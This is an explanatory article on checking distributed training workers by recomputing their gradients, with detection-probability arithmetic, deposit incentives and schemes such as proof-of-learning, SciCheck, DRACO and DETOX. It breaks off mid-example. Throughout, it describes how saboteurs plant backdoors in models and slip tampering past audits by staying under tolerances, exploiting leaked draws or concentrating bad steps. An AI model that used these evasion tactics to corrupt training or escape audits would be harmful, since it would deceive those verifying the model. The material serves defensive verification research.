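# Verifying Training Workers by Recomputing Their Work: Duplicated Gradients, Proof-of-Learning and Checkpoint Replay

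## What does it mean to check a training worker by redoing its work?

Recomputation is a way of checking the machines that train a neural network together. A verifier repeats part of one machine's assigned work and compares the result with what the machine reported. The method comes from the wider study of outsourced computing, where re-execution is the simplest scheme, as Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) note in *Proof-of-Learning*.

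The alternatives to redoing the work either miss some misbehaviour or require far more computation. Testing the finished model on a sample of inputs will miss misbehaviour that occurs only on rare ones, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes. A cryptographic proof would show that the worker ran the computation correctly, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. That is about 15 minutes for a single training step of a network with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Redoing a piece of work takes roughly as much computation as doing it the first time, and the checker can decide how many pieces to redo.

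Here, a worker is a machine, or a group of machines holding one copy of the model, that computes on the data assigned to it. The coordinator hands out the data, combines the results and decides what to check. The verifier is whoever repeats a piece of work. One party can have several of these roles. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) designed a protocol for strangers who pool their computers. It has no central coordinator, and the workers check one another.

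### One step of training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training improves them in small steps. In each step a worker receives a batch, which is a small sample of the training data, runs the model on it and measures the error with a score called the loss. It then computes the gradient, one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving each weight a short way against its gradient therefore tends to lower the loss. Jia and colleagues write the step as

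W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L(W_{i−1})

where W_i stands for the weights after step i, ∇L for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The rule that turns a gradient into new weights is the optimizer. The equation gives its plainest form. Adam, a common optimizer, also carries running averages over from earlier steps, and these take up twice as much memory as the weights do.

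In data-parallel training, many workers hold the same weights, and each computes a gradient on a different batch. The workers average their gradients and the optimizer applies the average, so all workers start the next step with identical weights. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models this way on several pods of 8,960 chips each, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). At that scale, a worker is rarely a single chip. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 225.8 billion parameters, trained on 6,144 graphics processors (GPUs), with each full copy spread over a group of them.

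Suppose three workers, A, B and C, train a toy model with a single weight, currently 5.0, and a learning rate of 0.1. They compute gradients of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 on their respective batches. The average is 2.0, so the weight moves to 5.0 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 4.8. If C reports −10.2 instead of 1.8, the average becomes −2.0 and the weight moves to 5.2, the same distance in the wrong direction. If C's owner knows the other two gradients, C can produce any average T by reporting 3T − 4.2. The same holds in a real run with plain averaging, where one malicious worker can shift the mean arbitrarily, as Gorbunov and colleagues point out.

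A report of −10.2 stands out next to 2.0 and 2.2, and the coordinator could throw it away. But if C reports 1.5, the average is 1.9 and the weight ends at 4.81 instead of 4.80. That report doesn't stand out, because honest gradients also differ when the batches differ. Gorbunov and colleagues clip outlying gradients in their protocol, but they also add recomputation because an attacker can stay under the clipping limit and spread the damage over many steps. To find out that C should have reported 1.8, someone has to recompute the gradient from C's batch and the weight 5.0.

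The error also carries over to the next step. All three workers start that step from a weight of 4.81 and compute gradients that are correct for that weight, so recomputing those gradients would not reveal the error. The smallest unit a verifier usually checks is a worker-step, which is one worker's gradient computation in one training step, and the check takes the starting weights as given.

### Three kinds of bad worker

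Some workers return wrong results because their operators want to save money. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, lists the usual shortcuts: dropping part of a batch, resubmitting an old gradient, and calculating at lower precision than agreed. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain that pays people to train models, includes a simple model of the incentive in which skipped stages of training cost nothing, so a trainer who does only a share ρ of the work pays ρ times the full cost. Skipping one step in a thousand therefore saves a tenth of one percent, which is hardly worth the risk, so a worker who cheats enough to save meaningful money will usually have skipped many steps.

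A worker can also return wrong results without intending to, because its hardware is faulty. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without raising any error signal. The training software treats the wrong value as valid, and the error passes through the gradient into the weights. Two teams with members at ByteDance published figures from the company's own clusters in July 2026. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one detected incident every eight days, which agrees fairly well with the Google Gemini team's estimate of one every one to two weeks for its own runs.

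In *SDCs in the Wild*, the other team, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), studied how 23 defective GPUs fail. Only a quarter of the faults had shown up in tests before deployment, while 40% emerged around a year into service. When the engineers reran the workload that had first revealed the fault, some chips got it wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. This inconsistency makes a defective chip hard to find. But recomputing a corrupted gradient on a healthy machine still reveals the error, because that machine will return the right number whether or not the fault recurs.

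A person who controls a worker may also tamper on purpose, rarely and carefully. The aim may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied organisations that jointly adapt a language model by exchanging small add-on modules. When nobody filtered the modules, one participant who poisoned its own module could make the neighbours' models refuse prompts containing the trigger, with a success rate of 48–63%, although the neighbours had never seen a poisoned example. Such a saboteur does not need to save anything, so he can work honestly nearly all the time and choose when to tamper.

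It is less clear how few moments of tampering an attack needs. *SENTINEL* (2026) warns that some attacks do their damage within a few steps, so random checks can miss them. By contrast, Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, expects that an attacker who poisons very few samples may end up with an attack that no longer works. Both may be right, because *SENTINEL* concerns corrupted signals passed between parts of a model, while Berghoff concerns poisoned training data. The verifier's chance of catching an attack depends on the number of tampered units, m, and the audit fraction, φ, which is the share of all units that the verifier recomputes.

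### The pattern behind every scheme

Schemes against all of these workers have the same five parts, and C's false 1.5 can serve to walk through them.

C first commits to its result by publishing a hash of its gradient, a short string computed from the data. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same string, so C's owner can no longer claim that the report was 1.8 all along, even though the gradient can stay private for now. For long records, Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal office for information security, uses a hash tree, which combines the hashes of all entries, level by level, into one root hash. A worker publishes only the root and can later prove that any entry belongs under it by supplying a few intermediate hashes. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the weights and optimizer state of Llama-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, took around 15 seconds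 on an ordinary processor.

The units to check are chosen only after the commitment. If C's owner knew the selection beforehand, he would do the work honestly on those steps alone. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, the workers therefore generate random numbers jointly, so that no attacker can predict or steer the draw. Su and colleagues compute the selection from the committed hashes and a public random value that does not exist until the hashes are out. For Gemini 2.5, Google's engineers instead repeated any step with suspicious metrics. They replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about 15 steps in every 100,000. Replaying only suspicious steps takes little compute, but it depends on a visible symptom. C's 1.5 has none, and some hardware faults have hardly any. Xia and colleagues injected errors into small language models and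 found that corrupting the queries and keys in the attention mechanism barely disturbed the loss at the time but caused the largest deviation at the end of training.

The verifier then recomputes the work. For C's worker-step, it needs only the batch, the settings and the weight 5.0. For longer stretches, it needs a checkpoint, which is a saved training state from which the run can resume. A checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Rerunning logged steps from a checkpoint with the same data and settings is called a replay. Workers can also act as verifiers. In Gorbunov and colleagues' method, randomly chosen workers skip their own gradient for one step and recompute another worker's. Arun and colleagues give the whole job to two or more providers. If the results differ, a referee finds the first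 operation on which the providers disagree and recomputes only that operation.

The verifier compares its 1.8 with C's committed 1.5 and finds that they don't match. If honest machines produce identical bits, comparing hashes is enough. Otherwise, rounding differences between machines force the verifier to accept any result within a tolerance δ.

The response to a mismatch depends on the kind of worker the designers had in mind. Gorbunov and colleagues ban the culprit, and they also ban a verifier if the other workers recompute the gradient and find the accusation false. Su and colleagues withhold the payment and confiscate part of a deposit. With a defective GPU there is nobody to punish, so Lei and colleagues report the device and return the run to an earlier checkpoint. The rollback matters in the other cases too, since banning C doesn't correct the 4.81. Little work is lost if the mismatch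 is detected immediately. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, could contain the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters by recomputing only the latest step. If the mismatch is detected a thousand steps later, the coordinator must either redo those steps or accept the result.

Three families of schemes use this pattern. In duplication, the coordinator gives the same batch to two workers during the training step and compares their gradients. It can do this for every batch or a random share of them.

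In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced, the worker keeps a log of checkpoints, batch indices, data hashes and settings as it trains. A verifier later repeats the training for selected stretches of the log and accepts them if the resulting weights match the logged checkpoints within the tolerance.

Su and colleagues' version of checkpoint replay applies to a run whose batches, random seeds and settings are fixed before training begins, so the worker has no choices to make. The verifier loads one checkpoint, reruns the s steps to the next checkpoint and compares the result with the worker's.

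### What a passed check establishes

When the results match, the verifier knows, up to the tolerance, that the worker performed the declared computation on the declared data in the units that the verifier redid. A match does not show whether the data or the training recipe is harmless.

Suppose somebody slipped poisoned examples into C's batch before C received it, and the correct gradient on this batch is 1.5. C reports 1.5, the verifier computes 1.5, and the check passes. The average is still 1.9 and the weight still ends at 4.81. Berghoff says that his method guarantees the stated data went into the training, but that finding manipulated data among them is a separate job, for which he did not consider the tools of 2020 reliable. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aim to let a verifier establish which data produced a model, including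 whether a particular harmful source was among them, but someone still has to know that the source is harmful.

The training recipe can be at fault even when every example is clean. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, cites research in which manipulating the batch order was enough to spoil what a model learned. Goldwasser and colleagues run a standard training algorithm faithfully on the given data and tamper only with its random numbers. This plants a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the model and the data. A replay with the same random numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly, so the model would pass the check. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable rests on cryptographic assumptions and covers simple kinds of model, not large language models.

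Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers used in training, or that several servers draw them jointly, so that the trainer cannot choose them. If the coordinator fixes the seeds in advance, a worker already cannot manipulate the random numbers, but whoever wrote the training recipe still can. The remedy suits a trainer who only rents out computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues offer no solution for the considerably harder case where the client also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the training.

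## How likely is a random check to catch a cheating worker?

A random check catches a worker only if it lands on a unit in which the worker tampered. Suppose the verifier decides separately for every unit whether to recompute it, and does so with probability φ. It passes over any particular tampered unit with probability 1 − φ. Because the decisions are independent, it passes over two tampered units with probability (1 − φ)², and over all m of them with probability (1 − φ)^m. In all other cases at least one check hits, so

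detection probability = 1 − (1 − φ)^m

This assumes for the moment that a recomputation always exposes a bad unit and never condemns a good one. For some typical values the results are:

| Audit fraction φ | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | above 99.99% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | above 99.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

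The verifier has at least a 95% chance of catching one or more of m tampered units when (1 − φ)^m is at most 0.05, which requires m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − φ). The minimum is 299 tampered units at φ = 1% and 59 at φ = 5%, or roughly 3/φ. If only one unit is tampered with, the chance of catching it is φ, so a verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching a single false gradient has to recompute 95% of the run.

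For a given number of random checks, the chance of catching a cheating worker depends on the share of steps the worker tampered with. If a lazy worker skips 1% of a million worker-steps, or 10,000 of them, the verifier needs only 299 random checks, or 0.03% of the run, to catch that worker with 95% probability. The same number would be enough for a run of ten million steps if the worker still skipped 1%. A saboteur who needs a fixed number of bad steps is harder to catch in a longer run, because those steps are a smaller share of it and 299 checks are less likely to include one.

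### Drawing a fixed number of units

In practice a verifier usually has a budget, so it draws a fixed number of units, q, without drawing any unit twice. If two units in a run of ten are tampered and the verifier checks three, the first check misses with probability 8/10. After a miss, seven of the remaining nine units are honest, so the second check misses with probability 7/9, and if it does, the third misses with probability 6/8. The product of these probabilities gives a 47% chance that all three checks miss, and so a 53% chance of detection. The first formula, with φ = 30%, would give 51%.

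For N units in total, the general form is

detection probability = 1 − C(N − m, q) / C(N, q)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing the outsourced fine-tuning of language models, rests on the same kind of sampling. It counts as m the units that the check would actually reject, which may be fewer than the units the worker altered.

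The two formulas rarely differ by much. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning by companies that keep their models secret, gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are bad and the client checks ten. The client has about a 65% chance of catching at least one bad block, against 63.4% in the table above. The table's figure is slightly lower because independent decisions sometimes produce fewer than ten checks.

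### How much a saboteur can get through

The worker chooses m, and some saboteurs care more about how many bad results survive than about staying unnoticed. This problem predates large-scale machine learning. Around 2001, volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent work to hundreds of thousands of home computers, and any volunteer could return false results.

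Volunteer computing projects usually guarded against sabotage by giving every task to at least two volunteers and comparing their answers, which at least doubles the work. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes spot-checking, which takes less computation. The coordinator checks a random share φ of each volunteer's results. If it catches a volunteer cheating, it discards everything they have submitted and bars them from the project. The computation takes 1/(1 − φ) times as long, which is 11% longer at φ = 10%.

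Under that rule, a saboteur's m bad results survive only if all of them escape detection, so the expected number of survivors is m(1 − φ)^m. This number is small when m is small, because the saboteur submits few bad results, and when m is large, because the coordinator almost certainly catches the saboteur. It peaks near m = 1/φ, at about 1/(eφ), where e ≈ 2.718. At φ = 1%, the saboteur's best plan is to submit about 100 bad results, of which 37 survive on average.

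This limit doesn't depend on the length of the computation, so Sarmenta's bound on the share of wrong results falls as each worker does more work. The bound is (1/φne) · f/(1 − f), where n is the number of tasks per worker and f is the share of saboteurs among the workers. Spot-checks alone were enough if an error rate around 1% was acceptable. For stricter targets, he combined them with repeated computation. In simulations with 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, the combination reached one error in a million at about three times the basic running time. Repetition with majority voting would have needed more than 32 times the basic running time.

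The same arithmetic applies to training, but discarding bad results is harder. Volunteers worked on independent tasks, so the coordinator could discard one result without affecting the others. In training, discarding a bad step means rolling back every step after it. Barring is also less effective if a saboteur can leave after l tasks and return under a new name. The bound then worsens to f/(φl), and a longer computation no longer lowers it.

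### Many steps in one interval

The exponent m is the number of units, and a unit can contain many steps. Su and colleagues model a run of one million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which gives 500 intervals. At φ = 5%, the verifier replays 25 of them, or 50,000 steps.

If a worker tampers with 59 steps, each in a different interval, the verifier catches the worker with 96% probability, provided the comparison can detect one bad step among 2,000. If all 59 are in the same interval, the probability is only 5%, and it stays at 5% even if the worker corrupts all 2,000 steps of that interval, because the verifier must still happen to draw it. A verifier who drew 50,000 single steps instead would do the same amount of replay and catch the worker with about 95% probability, wherever the 59 steps were.

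Checking single steps requires the worker to store a checkpoint for every step. A compromise is to draw single steps but start each replay at an earlier checkpoint, so that the replay also covers the steps in between. *ReplayAudit* therefore distinguishes the chance that a tampered step is drawn from the chance that some replay covers it.

A saboteur who concentrates the tampering would probably choose the end of the run, where little honest training follows to dilute the effect. The verifier can respond by checking some phases more often than others. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes this option in its scheme for verifying privacy-preserving training. Each step t has its own hidden checking probability p_t, and the detection probability becomes 1 minus the product of (1 − p_t) over the tampered steps.

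Suppose the verifier checks the last tenth of the units with probability 23% and the rest with probability 3%, which keeps the average at 5%. An attacker who tampers with ten units in the last tenth is then caught with probability 93%, up from 40% under uniform checking, but one who tampers with ten units elsewhere is caught with probability only 26%. The scheme helps if the verifier correctly predicts where tampering is most useful to the attacker, but hurts if the attacker works out which units are checked less often and tampers with those instead. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* uses uniform probabilities in all its experiments, so the scheme remains untested.

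### Missed errors and false alarms

A verifier may recompute a tampered unit and still accept it, because the difference lies within the tolerance δ. Let d be the probability that it recognises a recomputed bad unit. Each tampered unit then leads to an alarm with probability φd, and the formula becomes

detection probability = 1 − (1 − φd)^m

With φ = 5% and d = 50%, the verifier needs 119 tampered units for a 95% chance, up from 59.

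Multiplying by d assumes that the check recognizes each bad unit independently of the others. This is reasonable when the size of the error varies from unit to unit. But a careful attacker may keep every error just below the tolerance, in which case d is zero and even auditing every unit would not catch the attacker.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If the verifier wrongly rejects an honest unit with probability r, then n checks on honest work produce nr false alarms on average, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. Su and colleagues replayed honest training on different kinds of GPU. Before they widened their tolerance threefold for actual use, it rejected 0.433% of honest steps in the worst workload. At that rate, a verifier who checks 1% of a million steps one at a time would raise about 43 false alarms in 10,000 checks, even if no one cheated. One tampered step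 would add 0.01 alarms on average. Nearly every alarm would therefore be false, so the verifier couldn't punish anyone on the basis of a single alarm.

Replaying the flagged steps a second time takes very little compute, because only 43 steps in a million are flagged. The second replay helps if an honest worker's result differed from the verifier's by chance. But if the two used different kinds of chip that consistently round an operation differently, the second replay will fail like the first, and the verifier has to repeat the step on the same kind of chip that the worker used.

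Longer intervals mean fewer checks and so fewer false alarms. Su and colleagues assume that an honest worker fails the whole audit with a probability of 0.5%. For 25 intervals, that requires a false rejection rate of about 0.02% per interval. With the widened tolerance, they saw no false rejections when they switched between GPUs, and a rate of at most 0.1% when they changed the input length or which layers they trained. But when they calibrated the tolerance on one dataset and applied it to another, they rejected 1.1% of honest units. They measured these rates on single steps. If the 1.1% rate also held for long intervals, an honest worker would fail a 25-interval audit about one time in four, so auditors should recalibrate the tolerance for new data.

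### Why the draw must stay secret until the worker has committed

These probabilities assume that the choice of units to check is independent of the choice of units to tamper with. If a worker learns the draw before committing to its results, the detection probability falls to zero at any φ below 100%. The worker could even wait for the draw and then compute only the chosen units.

Even partial control over the draw can let a worker escape detection. Suppose the selection depended only on the hashes he publishes. With 59 tampered units at φ = 5%, he would have about a 5% chance of escaping a single draw. But before publishing, he could change an insignificant digit in one checkpoint, hash it again and look at the new selection. He would need about 21 attempts on average to find a selection that misses all his tampered units. Su and colleagues prevent this search by adding the public random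 value after the commitment.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) provides both a measurement of the detection formula and an example of a random draw that leaks. The scheme is designed to let scientists verify one another's training runs. The verifier can't simply retrain the model and compare final weights, because two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different weights. Short segments are repeatable, though, so the verifier replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments from the trainer's checkpoints. The verifier also trains its own reference model and uses gradient statistics from that run to train a detector for suspicious gradients.

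Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a multilayer perceptron that classified particle-physics data, a convolutional network that told cats from dogs and an autoencoder that reconstructed handwritten digits. In the main experiment they did 1,620 training runs, some honest and some with one of three attacks. The first attack flipped the sign of 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradient entries in every step. The second corrupted the same shares of the training examples. In the third, the trainer skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps and filled the record with slightly altered copies of earlier statistics.

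The F1 score measures the verifier's accuracy by combining the share of cheating runs it rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that rejects everything would score 0.40 here. The verifier scored 0.966 on the perceptron, 0.906 on the convolutional network and 0.976 on the autoencoder. It rejected 4.4% of the honest convolutional runs and none of the other honest runs. It caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted examples, because these attacks spoil every step and any replayed segment will expose them.

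The only cheating runs that got through were fabricated ones, and replay caught nearly all of the fabricated runs that were stopped. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the statistical detectors picked out the fabricated one at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The detectors did catch sign-flipping when enough entries were flipped. Flipping a share x of the entries multiplies the detector's measure by (1 − 2x)², and runs with 30% flipped fell clearly below the limit. With 10% flipped, the detector missed every run on two of the three networks.

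If a share x of the segments is fabricated and the verifier replays q segments, the verifier catches the run with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − x)^q. For q = 10, the share of fabricated runs that pass should therefore be at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% at the three levels of fabrication. The measured shares were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero.

The 49% came from the convolutional network with 10% fabricated, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those runs, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. The exact probability of such a miss was 30%, so this many misses should occur only about 1% of the time, but with nine such measurements the result may be due to chance. In the remaining run, a draw landed on the segment in which training had stopped, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, and the error of 0.58 stayed below the tolerance of 0.65. The bound doesn't cover this case, because d is below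 1.

To catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, the verifier would need to replay 29 segments, which takes one to four seconds on these tiny models. The scheme is demanding because of the reference run, which brings the total computation to 1.5–2.3 times that of one retraining. A single tampered segment is again much harder to catch. Ten draws have a 12% chance of catching it in the convolutional runs, which have 83 segments, and a 1.5% chance in the much longer perceptron runs.

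The leak comes from an attempt to save storage. A trainer who keeps every checkpoint until the end needs up to 3.8 gigabytes, even for a model with half a million parameters. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer commit to its checkpoints after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The draw for that epoch follows immediately, and the trainer keeps only the chosen segments. This cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

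But the total number of draws is fixed. Once the tenth segment has been drawn, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without risk. With ten random draws over a long run, the last one falls on average ten elevenths of the way through, so the trainer can safely fabricate about 9% of the run. Nguyen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability. The trainer then can't use earlier draws to predict later ones, but the number of checks varies from run to run. Their experiments made all the draws at the start and didn't include a trainer who watches them, so neither the weakness nor the fix has been tested.

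They also note that their protocol doesn't yet require each segment to start from the weights where the previous one ended. A trainer could commit to segments of one honest run and submit the model from another run. A verifier could prevent this by checking that the hash of each segment's final weights matches the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and that the last hash matches the submitted model.

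### When cheating stops paying

A verifier can tolerate a low detection probability if the penalty for being caught is large enough. This idea also dates from the time of volunteer computing, when companies began to consider paying people for their computers' idle hours. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed a weaker scheme that only makes cheating unprofitable, and stronger ones in which participants prove, with high probability, that they did most of their work. *Distributed Computing with Payout*, by Golle and Stubblebine, likewise assumes that participants want money.

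A verifier needs to check very little to deter a worker who only wants to save effort. Suppose the job pays R and costs the worker C to do honestly, and the coordinator withholds all of R if a check fails. A worker who skips a share x of the units saves xC. If the verifier checks one random unit, it finds a skipped one with probability x, so the worker loses xR on average. This expected loss exceeds the saving as long as R is greater than C. One reliable check would therefore be enough, without any deposit, if all units cost the same and the worker cares only about the average outcome.

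The deposit becomes necessary when a worker gains something else from the deviation, such as a bribe for planting a backdoor. Su and colleagues write V for this private value, L for the part of the deposit that a failed audit costs the worker, C′ for the cost of the dishonest run, p for the probability of detection and η for the probability that an honest worker fails the audit. The expected profits are

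honest: (1 − η)R − C − ηL

dishonest: (1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

Subtracting the second from the first shows that honesty pays better when

(p − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

The left side is what the worker loses if caught, weighted by how much more likely a cheating worker is to fail the audit than an honest one. The right side is the worker's possible gain from cheating, which is the saved cost plus the private value of the deviation if it goes unnoticed. If p is no larger than η, no deposit can make honesty the better choice.

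For their million-step run, which fine-tunes a small part of a language model, with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $2,436 at φ = 1%, $493 at φ = 5% and $256 at φ = 10%. These figures fit a formula of $24.34 divided by φ, plus the fee for the committee that does the checking. Dividing by φ cautiously assumes that the worker tampers with a single interval, but it leaves out false rejections. With their η of 0.5%, p − η at φ = 1% is half of p, so the deposit would have to be roughly twice as large.

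*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) uses workers' earnings as the deposit in a network whose members run finished AI models for one another. The audit rate the network needs is inversely proportional to the worker's stake. The minimum rate is 0.079% for a worker who handles 200 jobs a day and a hundredth of that for one who handles 20,000. Either worker is therefore audited about once every six days.

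False alarms limit how often workers can be checked, because honest workers will leave if they lose their earnings too often. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* finds no workable checking rate when a check has a 90% chance of recognising a cheat and a 1% chance of flagging an honest result. The rate needed to deter cheats is higher than honest workers would accept, and larger stakes don't help because they move both limits together. A company may also have a reputation to lose, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that a single detection would permanently destroy trust in a provider.

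These penalties deter only someone who weighs them against the gain. Su and colleagues explicitly assume such participants, who are rational and maximise their payoff. Leaving aside the reward and the saved costs, the deposit has to exceed V(1 − p)/p, where V is the value of the sabotage to the saboteur and p is the chance of catching it. For one tampered interval, that is 19 times the value of the sabotage at φ = 5% and 99 times at φ = 1%. At φ = 5%, a deposit of $493 deters a saboteur who expects to gain up to about $26, while deterring someone to whom a backdoor in a widely used model is worth $1 million would take a deposit of $19 million. A government that wants the backdoor badly enough may not be deterred by any deposit.

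Other workers have no deposit to lose. An intruder who takes over somebody else's machine risks the owner's money, and a company that trains on its own cluster has no deposits to take. A deposit also can't deter a defective GPU. The coordinator can rely only on the probability of detection in these cases. A saboteur who needs to corrupt only one interval escapes detection 19 times out of 20 at φ = 5%, which is one of the two audit fractions that Su and colleagues recommend for their run.

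## What does duplicating work across workers catch, and what does it cost?

The other workers are the obvious candidates to redo the sampled work, because they already hold the current weights and run the same code. But they are also under suspicion, so a disagreement between two workers does little to show which one is wrong.

### Two copies reveal an error, three reveal its source

Suppose the coordinator gives worker C's batch to a second worker, D. C reports a gradient of 1.5 and D reports 1.8. One of them is wrong, but the coordinator can't tell which. If a third worker, E, also reports 1.8, then C is wrong, provided that at most one of the three workers is wrong.

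Suppose the coordinator wants to withstand up to f bad workers. If only f workers compute each gradient, all of them may be bad and agree on the same false value. With f + 1 copies, at least one comes from an honest worker, so any tampering produces a mismatch. To correct the gradient by majority vote, the coordinator needs 2f + 1 copies, because at least f + 1 honest reports then outnumber at most f false ones. With 2f copies, the vote can end in a tie. Detection adds f times the computation of the original run, and correction adds 2f times. Withstanding one bad worker therefore takes 100% more computation for detection or 200% more for correction, and withstanding five takes 500% or 1,000% more.

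These numbers apply to dishonest workers who coordinate their false results. Defective chips don't coordinate, so two faulty GPUs would hide an error only if they happened to produce the same wrong number. Running two copies on different machines therefore exposes nearly every hardware fault, however many chips are defective. Whether the check is for dishonest workers or defective chips, rounding differences between chips can make correct copies disagree.

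Duplicating every worker's computation even once halves the number of workers doing new work. *SENTINEL* gives an example with 320 workers, where 160 would train the model and 160 would only repeat their work. Redundant computation has a similar overhead when it is used to recover from crashes. According to *Chameleon* (2025), a paper on keeping a run going when machines fail, it allows fast recovery but nearly doubles computation and memory while nothing is failing.

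### Correcting every step

A worker is called Byzantine if it may return anything. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that Byzantine workers have unlimited computing power, know the data, the algorithm and the defences, and work together. Only the coordinator is assumed to be honest. The paper proves that to tolerate f Byzantine workers and still recover the exact gradient in every step, the coordinator needs at least 2f + 1 copies, however the workers encode their reports.

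DRACO reaches this minimum in two ways. In the repetition code, the coordinator divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. Every worker in a group computes the same gradients and sends their sum, and the coordinator takes a majority vote within each group. In the cyclic code, the batches form a circle, and each worker computes the gradients of 2f + 1 neighbouring batches. It sends a single weighted sum, so it sends no more numbers than a worker with one batch (apart from some bookkeeping with complex numbers). The coordinator chooses the weights so that it can identify which workers sent false sums and recover the true total from the others. Both codes produce the same model as training without an attack.

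Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 machines, with one, three or five attackers in each step. Some attackers reversed their gradient and multiplied it by 100, and others sent the same constant every time. They compared DRACO with the geometric median, which replaces the average with the point that has the smallest total distance to all reported gradients. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, DRACO reached accuracies of 80–88% 2 to 5.5 times faster than the geometric median, which never reached 90%.

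For ResNet-152, a large image classifier at the time, the average seconds per step with five attackers sending constants were:

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

Withstanding five attackers takes eleven copies of the work. With that many copies, computing took almost 13 times as long as with plain averaging, but the whole step took only 2.3 times as long because each machine had only four images to process and spent most of its time exchanging gradients. In a run where computing takes most of the time, this protection would make the run take close to eleven times as long.

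*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses fewer copies but gives up exact recovery. The coordinator randomly sorts the workers into small groups of r, and each group votes on its gradient. A few groups may have a bad majority, so the coordinator combines the group results with a robust method, such as a median, which a few extreme values cannot shift much.

In their experiments, five of 45 workers were malicious and r was 3, so the extra computation was 200% instead of DRACO's 1,000%. With random grouping, an average of 0.43 of the 15 group results (3%) would be false, compared with 11% of the individual reports. The median is still necessary because the attackers have a 40% chance of controlling at least one group, and since the groups stay fixed, they would control it for the entire run.

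Rajput and colleagues tried an attack called "a little is enough", in which the attackers estimate the average and spread of the honest gradients, then send values just inside the normal range. Under this attack, training with the coordinate-wise median alone reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding the group votes raised this to 86.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, adding the votes raised accuracy from 8.6% to 59.5%.

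The number of copies also grows much more slowly in DETOX than in DRACO. For 100 attackers, DETOX's guarantee requires groups of 17, while DRACO would need 201 copies. But DETOX's proof assumes that at most one worker in 80 is malicious, and the experiments had one in nine. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments, and their good results are evidence only about the attacks tested.

### Adding copies only when they are needed

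A majority vote wastes most of its copies when every worker is honest. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) have the coordinator start with f + 1 copies, which is enough to detect tampering by up to f dishonest workers. If the copies don't match, the coordinator gives the batch to f more workers, takes the majority result and removes the workers that returned anything else. Each mismatch exposes at least one dishonest worker, so this can happen at most f times, and the extra computation over a long run is close to f times the original instead of 2f times.

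Their smallest example has three workers and f = 1. Suppose the true gradients of three batches are 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8. Worker A computes the first and second, B the second and third, and C the third and first. Each sends one combination instead of two gradients:

- A sends g₁ + 2g₂ = 6.4
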